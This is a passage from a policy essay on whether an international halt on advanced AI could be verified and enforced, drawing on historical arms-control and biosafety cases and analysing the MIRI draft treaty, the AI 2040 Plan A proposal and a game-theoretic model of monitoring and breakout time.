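It probably helped that the pause was narrow, that it lasted only about seven months, and that the people asking for it included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the technique and were giving up experiments of their own. Academic scientists also get little credit for an experiment they can't publish, so anyone who broke the pause would have had to reveal it to benefit. An AI company can profit from a model without publishing anything about it.

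The pause can be called "universally observed" only for laboratories that other scientists knew about. The Soviet Union secretly decided in about 1972 to use genetic engineering for biological weapons, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). There is no sign that Soviet military scientists did the postponed experiments during those months, but nobody in the West could have checked.

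The conference met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Its summary statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), let most of the work resume behind safeguards that matched the risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside them. The following year, the US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into rules for the research it funded. A scientist who ignored the rules could lose a grant, whereas AI developers get their money from customers and investors, who mostly want better models.

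### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. Britain's original draft also banned research and provided for on-site inspections. American and Soviet negotiators removed both, as Leitenberg (2014) recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. A member that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

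At the end of 1971, months before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, its leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. It came to include 40 to 50 facilities. Seven or eight reserve plants could together have started making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order.

Soviet officials lied about this for two decades. In 1990, Colonel Kanatjan Alibekov delivered the programme's written denial to a deputy foreign minister, who replied that he knew "none of what is written here is true", according to slides from the University of Maryland (2013).

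Part of the pressure to cheat came from Soviet scientists. Soviet biology had fallen behind, and Zilinskas describes how biologists "play[ed] the military card" to bring genetic engineering into the country. Researchers at an AI company that had promised to stop building advanced AI might likewise find a defence ministry willing to pay for their work.

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, but Leitenberg describes how US agencies went on using a double agent to tell the Soviets that it was continuing in secret. The National Security Council learned of this only in 1971. Leitenberg concludes from interviews with Soviet officials that the deception didn't affect their decision to cheat. Still, a government that wants others to believe it has stopped needs to control what its officials and spies tell them.

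The West got its first detailed inside account when the director of a major Soviet facility defected in October 1989, about 18 years after the expansion began. For a secret shared by 1,000 people to last 18 years on average, each person's chance of exposing it in a given year would have to be about 0.006%, far below the 0.5% in the earlier example. American AI researchers can quit, travel and call a journalist, so their chance of exposing a secret should be far higher, but the Soviet case is a warning against relying on whistleblowers in a closed state.

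Doubts remained even after the programme was exposed. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed, and Russia agreed to let Britain and the US visit its military laboratories. Talks on arranging the visits collapsed in 1996, and Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that three of those laboratories were still closed to outsiders. By contrast, American and European programmes paid to convert the civilian sites to peaceful work, which also gave outsiders access to them and assurance that the weapons work there had stopped.

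The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) still has no inspectors, and on 7 December 2026 the UN Secretary-General reminded members that it provides no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). The US resisted binding verification for decades, but according to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2025), a recent remark by President Trump, which Russia called "brilliant", offers an opening.

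### Accounting for South Africa's uranium

South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons and made the uranium core for a seventh. In February 1990, President F. W. de Klerk ordered his officials to dismantle them. They had melted down all the weapons uranium by September 1991, when an agreement took effect that let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect the country's nuclear material. De Klerk told the world about the weapons only in March 1993, the day after officials finished destroying the programme's documents.

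Inspectors could weigh the uranium that South Africa showed them, but they also had to find out whether it had kept some back. In an interview with PNNL, an American national laboratory, one inspector recalls that the agency had just learned from Iraq and North Korea that "correctness is not good enough", meaning that a declaration also had to be complete.

They started with the enrichment plant. Bombs need uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235, which makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium. The plant turned natural uranium into a little enriched product and a lot of depleted waste. If $F$, $P$ and $W$ are the weights of feed, product and waste, and each $x$ is the share that is uranium-235, then

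$$F x_F = P x_P + W x_W.$$

If the two sides don't match, either some uranium-235 is missing or somebody has measured wrongly. Errors in measuring the waste matter most because there is so much of it. NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* estimates that each weapon held 50 to 60 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Suppose seven cores of 55 kilograms were 90% uranium-235 and the waste was 0.3%. Making them would have taken about 84 tonnes of natural uranium and left nearly all of it as waste. If the waste was actually 0.24% uranium-235, another 50 kilograms of uranium-235 would be unaccounted for, enough for an eighth weapon.

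The inspectors' first uranium balance for South Africa's enrichment plant showed a discrepancy. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports that they greatly reduced it by reviewing the plant's records with South African officials, including the records of when it had shut down. They also used many thousands of operating records to work out how much bomb-grade uranium the plant could have produced. Both results were consistent with what South Africa had declared.

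The inspectors wrote only that it was "reasonable to conclude" that South Africa's figures were consistent. Nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the weapons programme, and the figures for a second enrichment plant still didn't balance. But South Africa let the inspectors into every site they asked to see and gave them a standing invitation to return. By September 1993, they had made 22 trips and more than 150 inspections.

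South Africa also had little reason to cheat, because the Cold War was over and the government was negotiating an end to white-minority rule. According to the New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty caused by domestic political change can make arms control possible, and South Africa seems to be a good example. The country still has its highly enriched uranium, but the IAEA monitors it remotely around the clock, according to a government reply published by the People's Assembly.

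### Why Iraq could not convince the United States

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and sent inspectors. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The US invaded in 2003, largely because it believed the programmes were still running. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) tries to explain why Iraq didn't let inspectors see everything.

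Iraq's earlier lies are part of the explanation. It hid most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. American analysts then expected Iraq to hide things well, so finding nothing didn't reassure them. In 2002 they concluded, almost entirely on presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing the weapons.

Iraq had also secretly destroyed many of its weapons in 1991. South Africa dismantled its weapons in secret too, but inspectors could still weigh the uranium, whereas destroyed germs and chemicals leave much less to measure.

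But Coe and Vaynman think Iraq obstructed inspections mainly because Saddam feared for his life. The US was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. To be sure that Iraq had no weapons, inspectors needed to search his palaces, which were big enough to hide serious weapons work, and question the Special Security Office, which had the job of hiding the weapons programmes and also guarded Saddam. Any inspection thorough enough to clear Iraq would have shown the US how to reach him. Almost all the inspections that Iraq obstructed were at sites like these.

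Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this problem Iraq would have accepted the inspections and there would have been no war. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because a US government that wanted to remove Saddam anyway might have rejected any inspection result. But they do explain why a country with nothing left to hide would act as if it were hiding something.

### Transparency against security

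Coe and Vaynman turn this into a general theory. In their model, one state could secretly arm and another tries to make sure that it doesn't. Let $\lambda$ be the chance that secret work produces the weapon in a given period, $\tau$ the chance that monitoring detects the work if it hasn't yet succeeded, $k$ the cost of the work and $G$ the gain from having the weapon. $S$ is the extra value of keeping the deal, which the state loses if it gets caught or if it succeeds and reveals its new weapon. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, the state will comply when

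$$[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \lambda G - k.$$

Other states have to watch a state more closely if it could build the weapon faster. Suppose $S$ is 10, $G$ is 60 and $k$ is 1. If secret work has a 10% chance of success per period, monitoring must catch at least 44% of it. If the chance is 15%, monitoring must catch at least 76%.

Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. There is also a maximum, the security requirement, because inspectors may learn where the state is weak. Beyond some level of openness, the other side would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal. If the maximum in the example is 60%, a deal is possible at the slower speed but not at the faster one.

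The theory fits the record between the world wars quite well. The great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count in the dockyards, but failed to agree on limits for armies and air forces, because those limits would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would reveal how few military supplies it had, which the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard".

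Negotiators can sometimes ease the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting military secrets. The US and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to eliminate their land-based intermediate-range missiles, after years of worrying about what inspectors might see. They agreed to measures that included a sensor at a factory exit, which could identify banned missiles without revealing the details of permitted ones. A neutral inspector who reports only whether a state is complying could also help, if both sides trust the inspector to resist infiltration.

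The Biological Weapons Convention fits poorly with the theory, which predicts no deal when states can't monitor each other from outside and won't allow inspections. The US probably signed because it had already given up biological weapons and had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so it didn't depend much on Soviet compliance. A developer that fears losing a race depends heavily on its rivals' compliance, so it would be unwise to accept a similar treaty without inspections.

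### What inspectors could expose at an AI developer

A company that allows inspection risks helping its rivals. An inspector who reads training code could pass on methods that took years to develop, and anyone who copied the model weights would have the product itself. A rival that learned enough might do better to break its own promise and restart development with both companies' methods. The inspected company would then have shortened its lead by proving that it had stopped. Anthropic faced a mild form of this problem when it redacted METR's evidence.

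A state has more to lose from inspections. Inspectors who map its data centres also produce a list of targets for missiles or sabotage. The same buildings may house military or intelligence work, much as Saddam's weapons secrets and his bodyguards shared an office. Inspections could also reveal that the state is further behind than its rivals thought, and encourage them to press their advantage.

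Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be milder where civilian firms own the sites and a free press already reports on them. Most American data centres fit that description better than any military computing site does. Methods that give an inspector only a yes or no, like the factory sensor, would help at both kinds of site, but engineers have so far tested them for AI only on a small scale.

### Giving up mirror life before anyone can build it

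Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things use mostly one form of each. A mirror organism would be built from the opposite forms. Scientists fear that mirror bacteria could evade immune systems, antibiotics and natural predators, and spread unchecked. In December 2024, 38 researchers called for a halt to efforts to create mirror life, as reported in Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024). Several of them had been trying to create it, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*.

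Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a further appeal after a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025. They agreed that nobody should create mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks" (quoted in Think Global Health). This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to create it. AI developers' policies, by contrast, have mostly let them continue until tests show a danger.

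Some American funders now refuse to pay for research aimed at creating mirror life, and a UNESCO committee has recommended a global moratorium. But *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) found no general moratorium in place over a year after the warning. Britain's main research funder had only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Nobody is responsible for checking laboratories, though *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports that scientists may now have a way to detect mirror life.

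Scientists still disagree about where to draw the line. Many regard a mirror ribosome, the structure that would build a mirror cell's proteins, as a key step towards mirror life, but it could also help to make medicines. Sebastian Oehm, who co-founded a company that works with mirror proteins, advises against drawing the line "just before the final bad outcome", because crossing it even slightly would then be dangerous. BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, which quotes him, also describes a proposal to keep sales of short pieces of mirror DNA legal but ban sales of anything close to a whole genome. Like a limit on chips, this would stop a project by restricting what its suppliers could sell.

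David Perrin, a biochemist, disputes the warning. He thinks that several common antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria and that drug-resistant germs are a bigger threat. Even people who doubt the danger lose little by waiting, because experts think mirror life is 10 to 30 years away, no group is known to be working towards it, and nobody earns money from it. The promise has held so far, but nobody has yet had much reason to break it.

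### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Oehm thinks mirror life is easier to deal with than most dangerous technologies because the useful part, mirror molecules, is fairly safe, and the dangerous part, mirror bacteria, is not very useful. An AI model that can find security flaws, by contrast, can help a company fix its software or help a criminal break into it.

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that technologies with both civilian and military uses are hardest to control when outsiders can't easily tell the uses apart and the technology is deeply embedded in both the economy and the armed forces. Both conditions apply to AI. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses look alike, and doing so exposes more secrets when the technology is widespread.

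Money makes AI even harder to renounce. South Africa's government was not selling its nuclear weapons, and the recombinant DNA pause ended before there was much of a biotechnology industry. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976, a year after Asilomar. Anthropic already takes in billions of dollars a quarter. Scientists could still pause AI research as Berg and his colleagues paused their experiments, but they would now need the agreement of companies with investors to repay.

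One advantage of private ownership is that a government can send inspectors into a company on its own territory and punish anyone who obstructs them, whereas no court could order the Soviet army to open its laboratories. Inspection works only if the government wants the company to stop.

AI models are also harder to account for than uranium. If somebody takes 50 kilograms of uranium from a store, the loss can be measured, but copying model weights leaves nothing missing. A developer that deletes a dangerous model is in Iraq's position, because it can show that one copy is gone but not that there are no others. Chips are more like uranium, since inspectors can count them, but a count doesn't show how the chips have been used.

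Finally, the amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays roughly the same from year to year, while the compute needed for a given level of AI may be falling by a factor of three each year. If the uranium requirement had fallen at that rate from 1993, the 55 kilograms in one South African weapon would have been enough for nine weapons by 1995, and inspectors would have had to recheck for discrepancies that had been too small to matter in 1993.

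## When would a halt between rival states hold?

A company's promise not to build advanced AI doesn't bind its government. The government can forbid the work or leave the choice to the company, but it can also order a classified programme and hire the company's researchers to run it. A pact between American companies also doesn't bind a developer in China. If a company will stop only when its foreign rivals do, governments have to arrange the halt.

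A government that stopped alone would gain little time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if only the United States halted. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest country would probably catch up within a couple of years. In Gan's catch-up model, rivals take about 12 months to catch up with a leader that halts.

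### MIRI's draft treaty

The MIRI draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It sets training limits far below today's frontier.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than $10^{24}$ operations | Banned |
| Training an existing model further with more than $10^{23}$ operations | Banned |
| Training above $10^{22}$ operations but within those limits | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and it may use only listed methods |
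| Keeping chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s together | Allowed only at a declared, monitored site |

Training GPT-6 Astra took an estimated 940 times as many operations as the first limit allows. The 16-chip rule helps enforce the training limits, because 16 H100s would need about two years to reach $10^{24}$ operations even under favourable assumptions.

Countries would have 120 days to bring all larger clusters into declared sites. Owners could keep their chips and go on running existing models. Countries that stayed out of the agreement could not buy AI chips from members, which would give them a reason to join.

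The United States and China would govern the agreement through a council that acts only by consensus. A surprise inspection needs the council's approval, so while these two countries are the only members, either could block an inspection on its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, and each country would still have its spies and satellites, but neither could count on getting inside the other's buildings.

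The researchers admit that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, risking leaks of secrets to inspectors, and imposing costs on industry and financial markets. It would also give governments powers they could abuse. They reply that without an agreement, between one and ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. If they are right about where the race leads, there is good reason to prefer the agreement, but the monitoring of researchers would still be just as intrusive.

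### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose estimates Gan uses, published a different proposal in July 2026. *AI 2040* presents the proposal, called Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction. In this scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen.

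*A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a scenario in which the United States and China reach a deal in 2029. They declare their compute and temporarily stop all new training. They also take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to sites that the other country's auditors can inspect. Companies then resume training under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. In 2035, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, the countries pause again and use it for alignment research until about 2040.

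In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says that companies would also have to publish how they train their models. That would help safety researchers and make cheating easier to spot. It would also let other companies and countries catch up, which he wants because he fears a monopoly on AI. An American president might find this requirement harder to accept than the inspections.

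Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* predicts that 98.5% of existing chips would be traced and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The untraced 1.5% of today's 20.2 million chips would be about 300,000, enough for ten simultaneous training runs of $10^{26}$ operations each. Koopmanschap and Barten expected about a million chips to remain untraced, though two governments with legal powers could probably do better than researchers working from public data.

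Plan A puts the chance that something like it happens at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo thinks that even if it does, there is about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

### How long to stop, and at what level

MIRI's researchers would keep their proposed halt in place for decades if necessary. Astral Codex Ten argues that a deal that achieves nothing for that long will probably collapse, as arms control agreements have. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. During a long halt, hidden chips would keep running, and better algorithms would let cheaters do more with them.

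The MIRI researchers reply that five years might not be enough to solve alignment, and that relying on AI to do the research would be an irresponsible gamble. They also want to stop before anyone has AI that can automate AI research. Once such a model exists, inspectors have to control both what people train and how they use the existing model. This is a serious problem for Plan A, which deliberately builds such models and runs huge numbers of them.

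The best-known criticism of Plan A is that chips would pile up during the deal. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. In Gan's model, the speed of research rises with the square root of compute, so if the deal broke down in 2040, research could restart 100 times as fast as with the original chips. Kokotajlo responds that the new data centres should be built so that the other country can destroy them if the deal fails. Among its suggestions for further work, *Plan A* mentions a version that would mainly limit compute instead of algorithms and would be easier to enforce.

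In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader objected that if the American government believed superintelligence was close and dangerous, it would take over the AI companies. A company's own promise to stop would then hardly matter.

### Washington and Beijing

In mid-2025, the MIRI researchers judged that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. President Trump has since rejected calls for regulation and signed an accord that leaves each company responsible for its own safety. The treaty would need a binding limit on American developers before inspectors could start work, and that would be a large change of policy.

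Astral Codex Ten bases its case that China would agree to a halt on China's interests, not on any offer from its government. Chinese leaders may also worry about losing control of AI, and because China is behind, an enforced tie would suit it. The United States has a motive to refuse because it is ahead. In the scenario, American leaders change their minds only after several alarming incidents.

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress relies heavily on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's. Gan's diffusion estimate supports this argument, but it relies on the AI Futures Project's own forecasts.

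### The least monitoring that deters cheating

Even two governments that both want a deal may be unable to trust each other to keep it. Gan models their choice with a small game. Each country values survival at 1 and control of advanced AI at another 4. They share control equally unless one breaks out, meaning it advances secretly and the other doesn't respond in time. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both hold back, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

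Each country therefore gets $0.9\times(1+2)-0.2=2.5$ from mutual restraint and $0.6\times(1+2)-0.8=1.0$ from a race. If only one country breaks out, it gets $0.8\times(1+4)-0.8=3.2$ and the country that waits gets $0.8\times1-0.2=0.6$. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **A advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race.

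Now suppose inspectors would find a secret programme at an average rate of $m$ times a month. The other country has a response window of $w$ months, after which it is too late to react. The chance that inspectors find nothing in that time is $e^{-mw}$. If they do find the programme, the other country restarts, and both get the race payoff of 1.0. A country will keep its promise if

$$2.5 \;\ge\; 1.0\,(1-e^{-mw}) + 3.2\,e^{-mw}.$$

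Subtracting 1.0 from both sides gives $1.5 \ge 2.2\,e^{-mw}$, and therefore

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(2.2/1.5)}{w} \approx \frac{0.383}{w}.$$

With a 12-month window, the monthly detection rate $m$ has to be at least 0.032. At that rate, inspectors would take about 31 months on average to find a secret programme and would have only a 32% chance of finding it within the window. That chance is enough to deter cheating because a state that cheats gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails.

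The halt would still worry anyone who thinks a single breakout could be fatal, because a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring.

### The most that each side will pay

An agreement is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. Gan assumes that monitoring at level $m$ costs each country $27m$, so the highest level they will accept is $1.5/27$, or about 0.056. A level of 0.032 is enough to deter cheating at the start and costs each country 0.86, so they can agree. Reducing the chance that cheating succeeds to 10% would cost each country 5.2, so both would rather race.

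The two limits are equal when the response window is about 6.89 months ($0.383/0.0556$). With a shorter window, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

Both countries keep acquiring chips during the pause, even though their AI capabilities stay the same. A country that starts cheating later therefore has more compute and needs less time to reach the level at which the leader paused.

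| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | What remains of the 1.5 gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The countries can sustain the agreement only until month 18.9, when the window reaches 6.89 months. Plan A's pause at expert level is meant to last five years, more than three times as long.

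In Gan's example of a 36-month pause, how long the agreement can hold depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. If that cost halves, a window of 3.45 months is enough, and the agreement can hold at least until month 31.8. By then the pause is so close to its end that a cheat couldn't catch up before the scheduled restart, so the game no longer applies. If the cost doubles, the countries need a window of 13.8 months. They have only 12 even on the first day, so the agreement never begins.

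If the leader needs two months to restart after discovering a breach, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. A better treaty would require both countries to do the same amount of safety research. In Gan's example, this requirement makes cooperation safer, raises its value from 2.5 to 2.6, and extends the agreement to month 25.5.

A halt is harder to sustain between closely matched countries. A follower six months behind the leader but with equal compute would need only 4.4 months to catch up, so at the original monitoring cost the agreement could not start. An American advantage in chips therefore makes an agreement easier to police. But if that advantage means the United States would win 55% of the control in a race, China gains less from holding back, and the agreement ends at month 10.8.

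The window shrinks in Gan's model because compute keeps growing. The MIRI draft lets the council cap the number of AI chips that factories make each year, and it bans research into more efficient chips. A strict enough cap would stop the window from shrinking. Plan A instead lets compute grow enormously and depends on being able to destroy it later.

### What survives without the invented numbers

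Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, and small changes to them have large effects. If mutual restraint were worth 2.2 instead of 2.5, with everything else the same, the countries would need a window of 13.6 months and could not begin a halt.

Gan's game covers only one round of decisions, so the payoff of 2.5 in that example assumes that restraint lasts until the outcome. If both governments expect the agreement to collapse in month 19, holding back in month 12 is worth less to them, and one may decide to cheat first. But governments that expect to renew an agreement many times have more to lose by breaking it. Gan doesn't model either effect, so month 18.9 could be too late or too early.

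The monitoring cost covers resources such as inspectors and equipment, but not the secrets that inspectors might learn. If those secrets are worth 0.3 to each country, 1.2 is left to spend on monitoring, the shortest workable window rises to 8.6 months, and the agreement ends around month 12. If they are worth more than 0.64, there is no agreement. A government could easily value its military secrets that highly, so this may be the most serious omission.

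Gan also assumes that a leader loses its position if it is overtaken, even briefly. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the leader during the halt but still loses the race, because the leader restarts on schedule and reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. Cheating has a payoff of 3.2 only if the follower can use its temporary lead, perhaps to attack the leader or steal its work.

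Even so, the direction of the main effect holds. While compute grows and capabilities stand still, a breakout takes less time the later it starts. If that time halves, inspectors have to work twice as fast to deter the same cheat, whatever numbers produced the prisoner's dilemma. A government also can't tell how much time it has from its lead in capability alone. It has to know how fast its rival could use the chips that rival has accumulated. Negotiators can learn very little from the exact breakout times in months.

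### Breakout time

Nuclear negotiators use "breakout time" to mean how long a country would need to make enough material for one bomb after deciding to break its promises. The 2015 agreement with Iran was meant to keep this at a year or more, to give other countries time to notice and respond. The MIRI researchers apply the same idea to superintelligence. For an agreement to work, other countries have to detect an attempt to build it, decide what to do and act before the attempt succeeds.

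The draft agreement sets short deadlines so that complaints can be decided quickly. An accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council then orders an inspection, the country must open the site within 24 hours. The procedure could take about a week, plus the time the two governments spend arguing.

It is hard to say whether that is fast enough, because nobody knows how much compute superintelligence needs, whereas physicists know roughly how much uranium a bomb needs. A country could also seize its monitored chips openly. Everyone would know at once but might have little time to respond. With a million H100s, the country would need only about 27 days to match the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra.

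If countries destroyed their existing chips and dismantled the factories, the MIRI researchers think breakout might take a decade or more, because a country that cheated would first have to rebuild the industry. They decided against this because it would end the use of existing AI, and because they think inspectors can track the chips. Keeping the chips makes the agreement easier to accept, but other countries then have to be ready to respond within weeks or months.

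### The threat to restart

In Gan's game, a country responds to a breach by restarting AI development. The threat to restart is believable because a country that discovers its rival cheating gets 1.0 if it restarts and 0.6 if it keeps waiting. By restarting, the country recovers half the control of advanced AI, a share worth 2. It has a 60% chance of surviving, so the expected gain is 1.2, which exceeds the 0.6 in extra development costs plus the 0.2 in extra danger.

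The threat to race stops working if a race is too dangerous. In Gan's simulated scenario, a race that begins at the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The control that a cheated country could recover by racing is therefore worth $0.2\times2=0.4$, less than the development costs alone. That country would do better to keep waiting, and a rival that knew this could cheat without fear of a race. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is survivable enough for the threat to be believable, but by month 10.4 monitoring costs too much.

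If full-speed development carries a lower risk of 25%, the threat to restart is believable from the first day, but the countries gain so little from restraint that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1. An agreement that relies on this threat needs governments that fear a race enough to avoid one but would still join if a rival started it.

The MIRI researchers think a race could kill everyone, so restarting one would make no sense to them. Their draft relies on sanctions and, as a last resort, force.

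### Sanctions and force

The threat of sanctions is easier to believe than the threat of a race or a war because sanctions do much less harm to the countries imposing them. Sanctions helped persuade Iran to accept limits on its nuclear programme in 2015. But North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions. Sanctions would probably work best against a smaller country that still needs years to catch up and has to import its chips. The United States and China are much harder to isolate, and either could veto UN Security Council action against itself.

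The draft also requires a country to give 12 months' notice before it withdraws, and to remove or disable its large clusters under supervision during that time. A country leaving in order to race would have no reason to comply, so the draft keeps former members subject to the same enforcement as everyone else.

That enforcement includes cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. The MIRI researchers cite several precedents, including Stuxnet, a computer virus that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. None of the countries in their examples could retaliate with nuclear weapons. A joint threat by the United States and China against a country without nuclear weapons would be credible.

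A threat to strike a nuclear-armed rival's data centres is believable only if the state making it fears superintelligence more than nuclear war. The draft treaty asks members not to treat a measured strike as an act of aggression, but a government that has already broken the treaty is unlikely to honour that clause when its data centres are attacked. The attacker would also have to be very sure of its evidence that the rival broke the treaty. Gan assumes that every finding is true, but real inspectors will sometimes raise false alarms.

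### Chips that the other side can destroy

Plan A is meant to make the threat of force less dangerous. Each country would hold switches that could disable the other's new data centres, or each would build its new data centres in third countries. The United States might build in Mongolia, for example, and China in Canada. According to 80,000 Hours, the other side could destroy data centres there without bloodshed or starting a world war. The MIRI researchers mention both ideas as possible additions to their own treaty.

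This threat is believable even if a race would be suicidal, because the country carrying it out doesn't have to restart anything. It could also make the punishment for cheating more severe. If a country that gets caught in Gan's game ends up with 0.6 instead of 1.0, the monitoring needed to deter cheating falls from $0.383/w$ to $0.314/w$, and the agreement lasts until about month 24 instead of month 18.9.

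But each country would have to trust the other not to use the switches first. A government planning to break the halt could first disable its rival's chips and invent a violation to justify it. Hackers might also take control of the switches. And a secret project would run on hidden chips that have no switch, so governments would still need another way to stop it.
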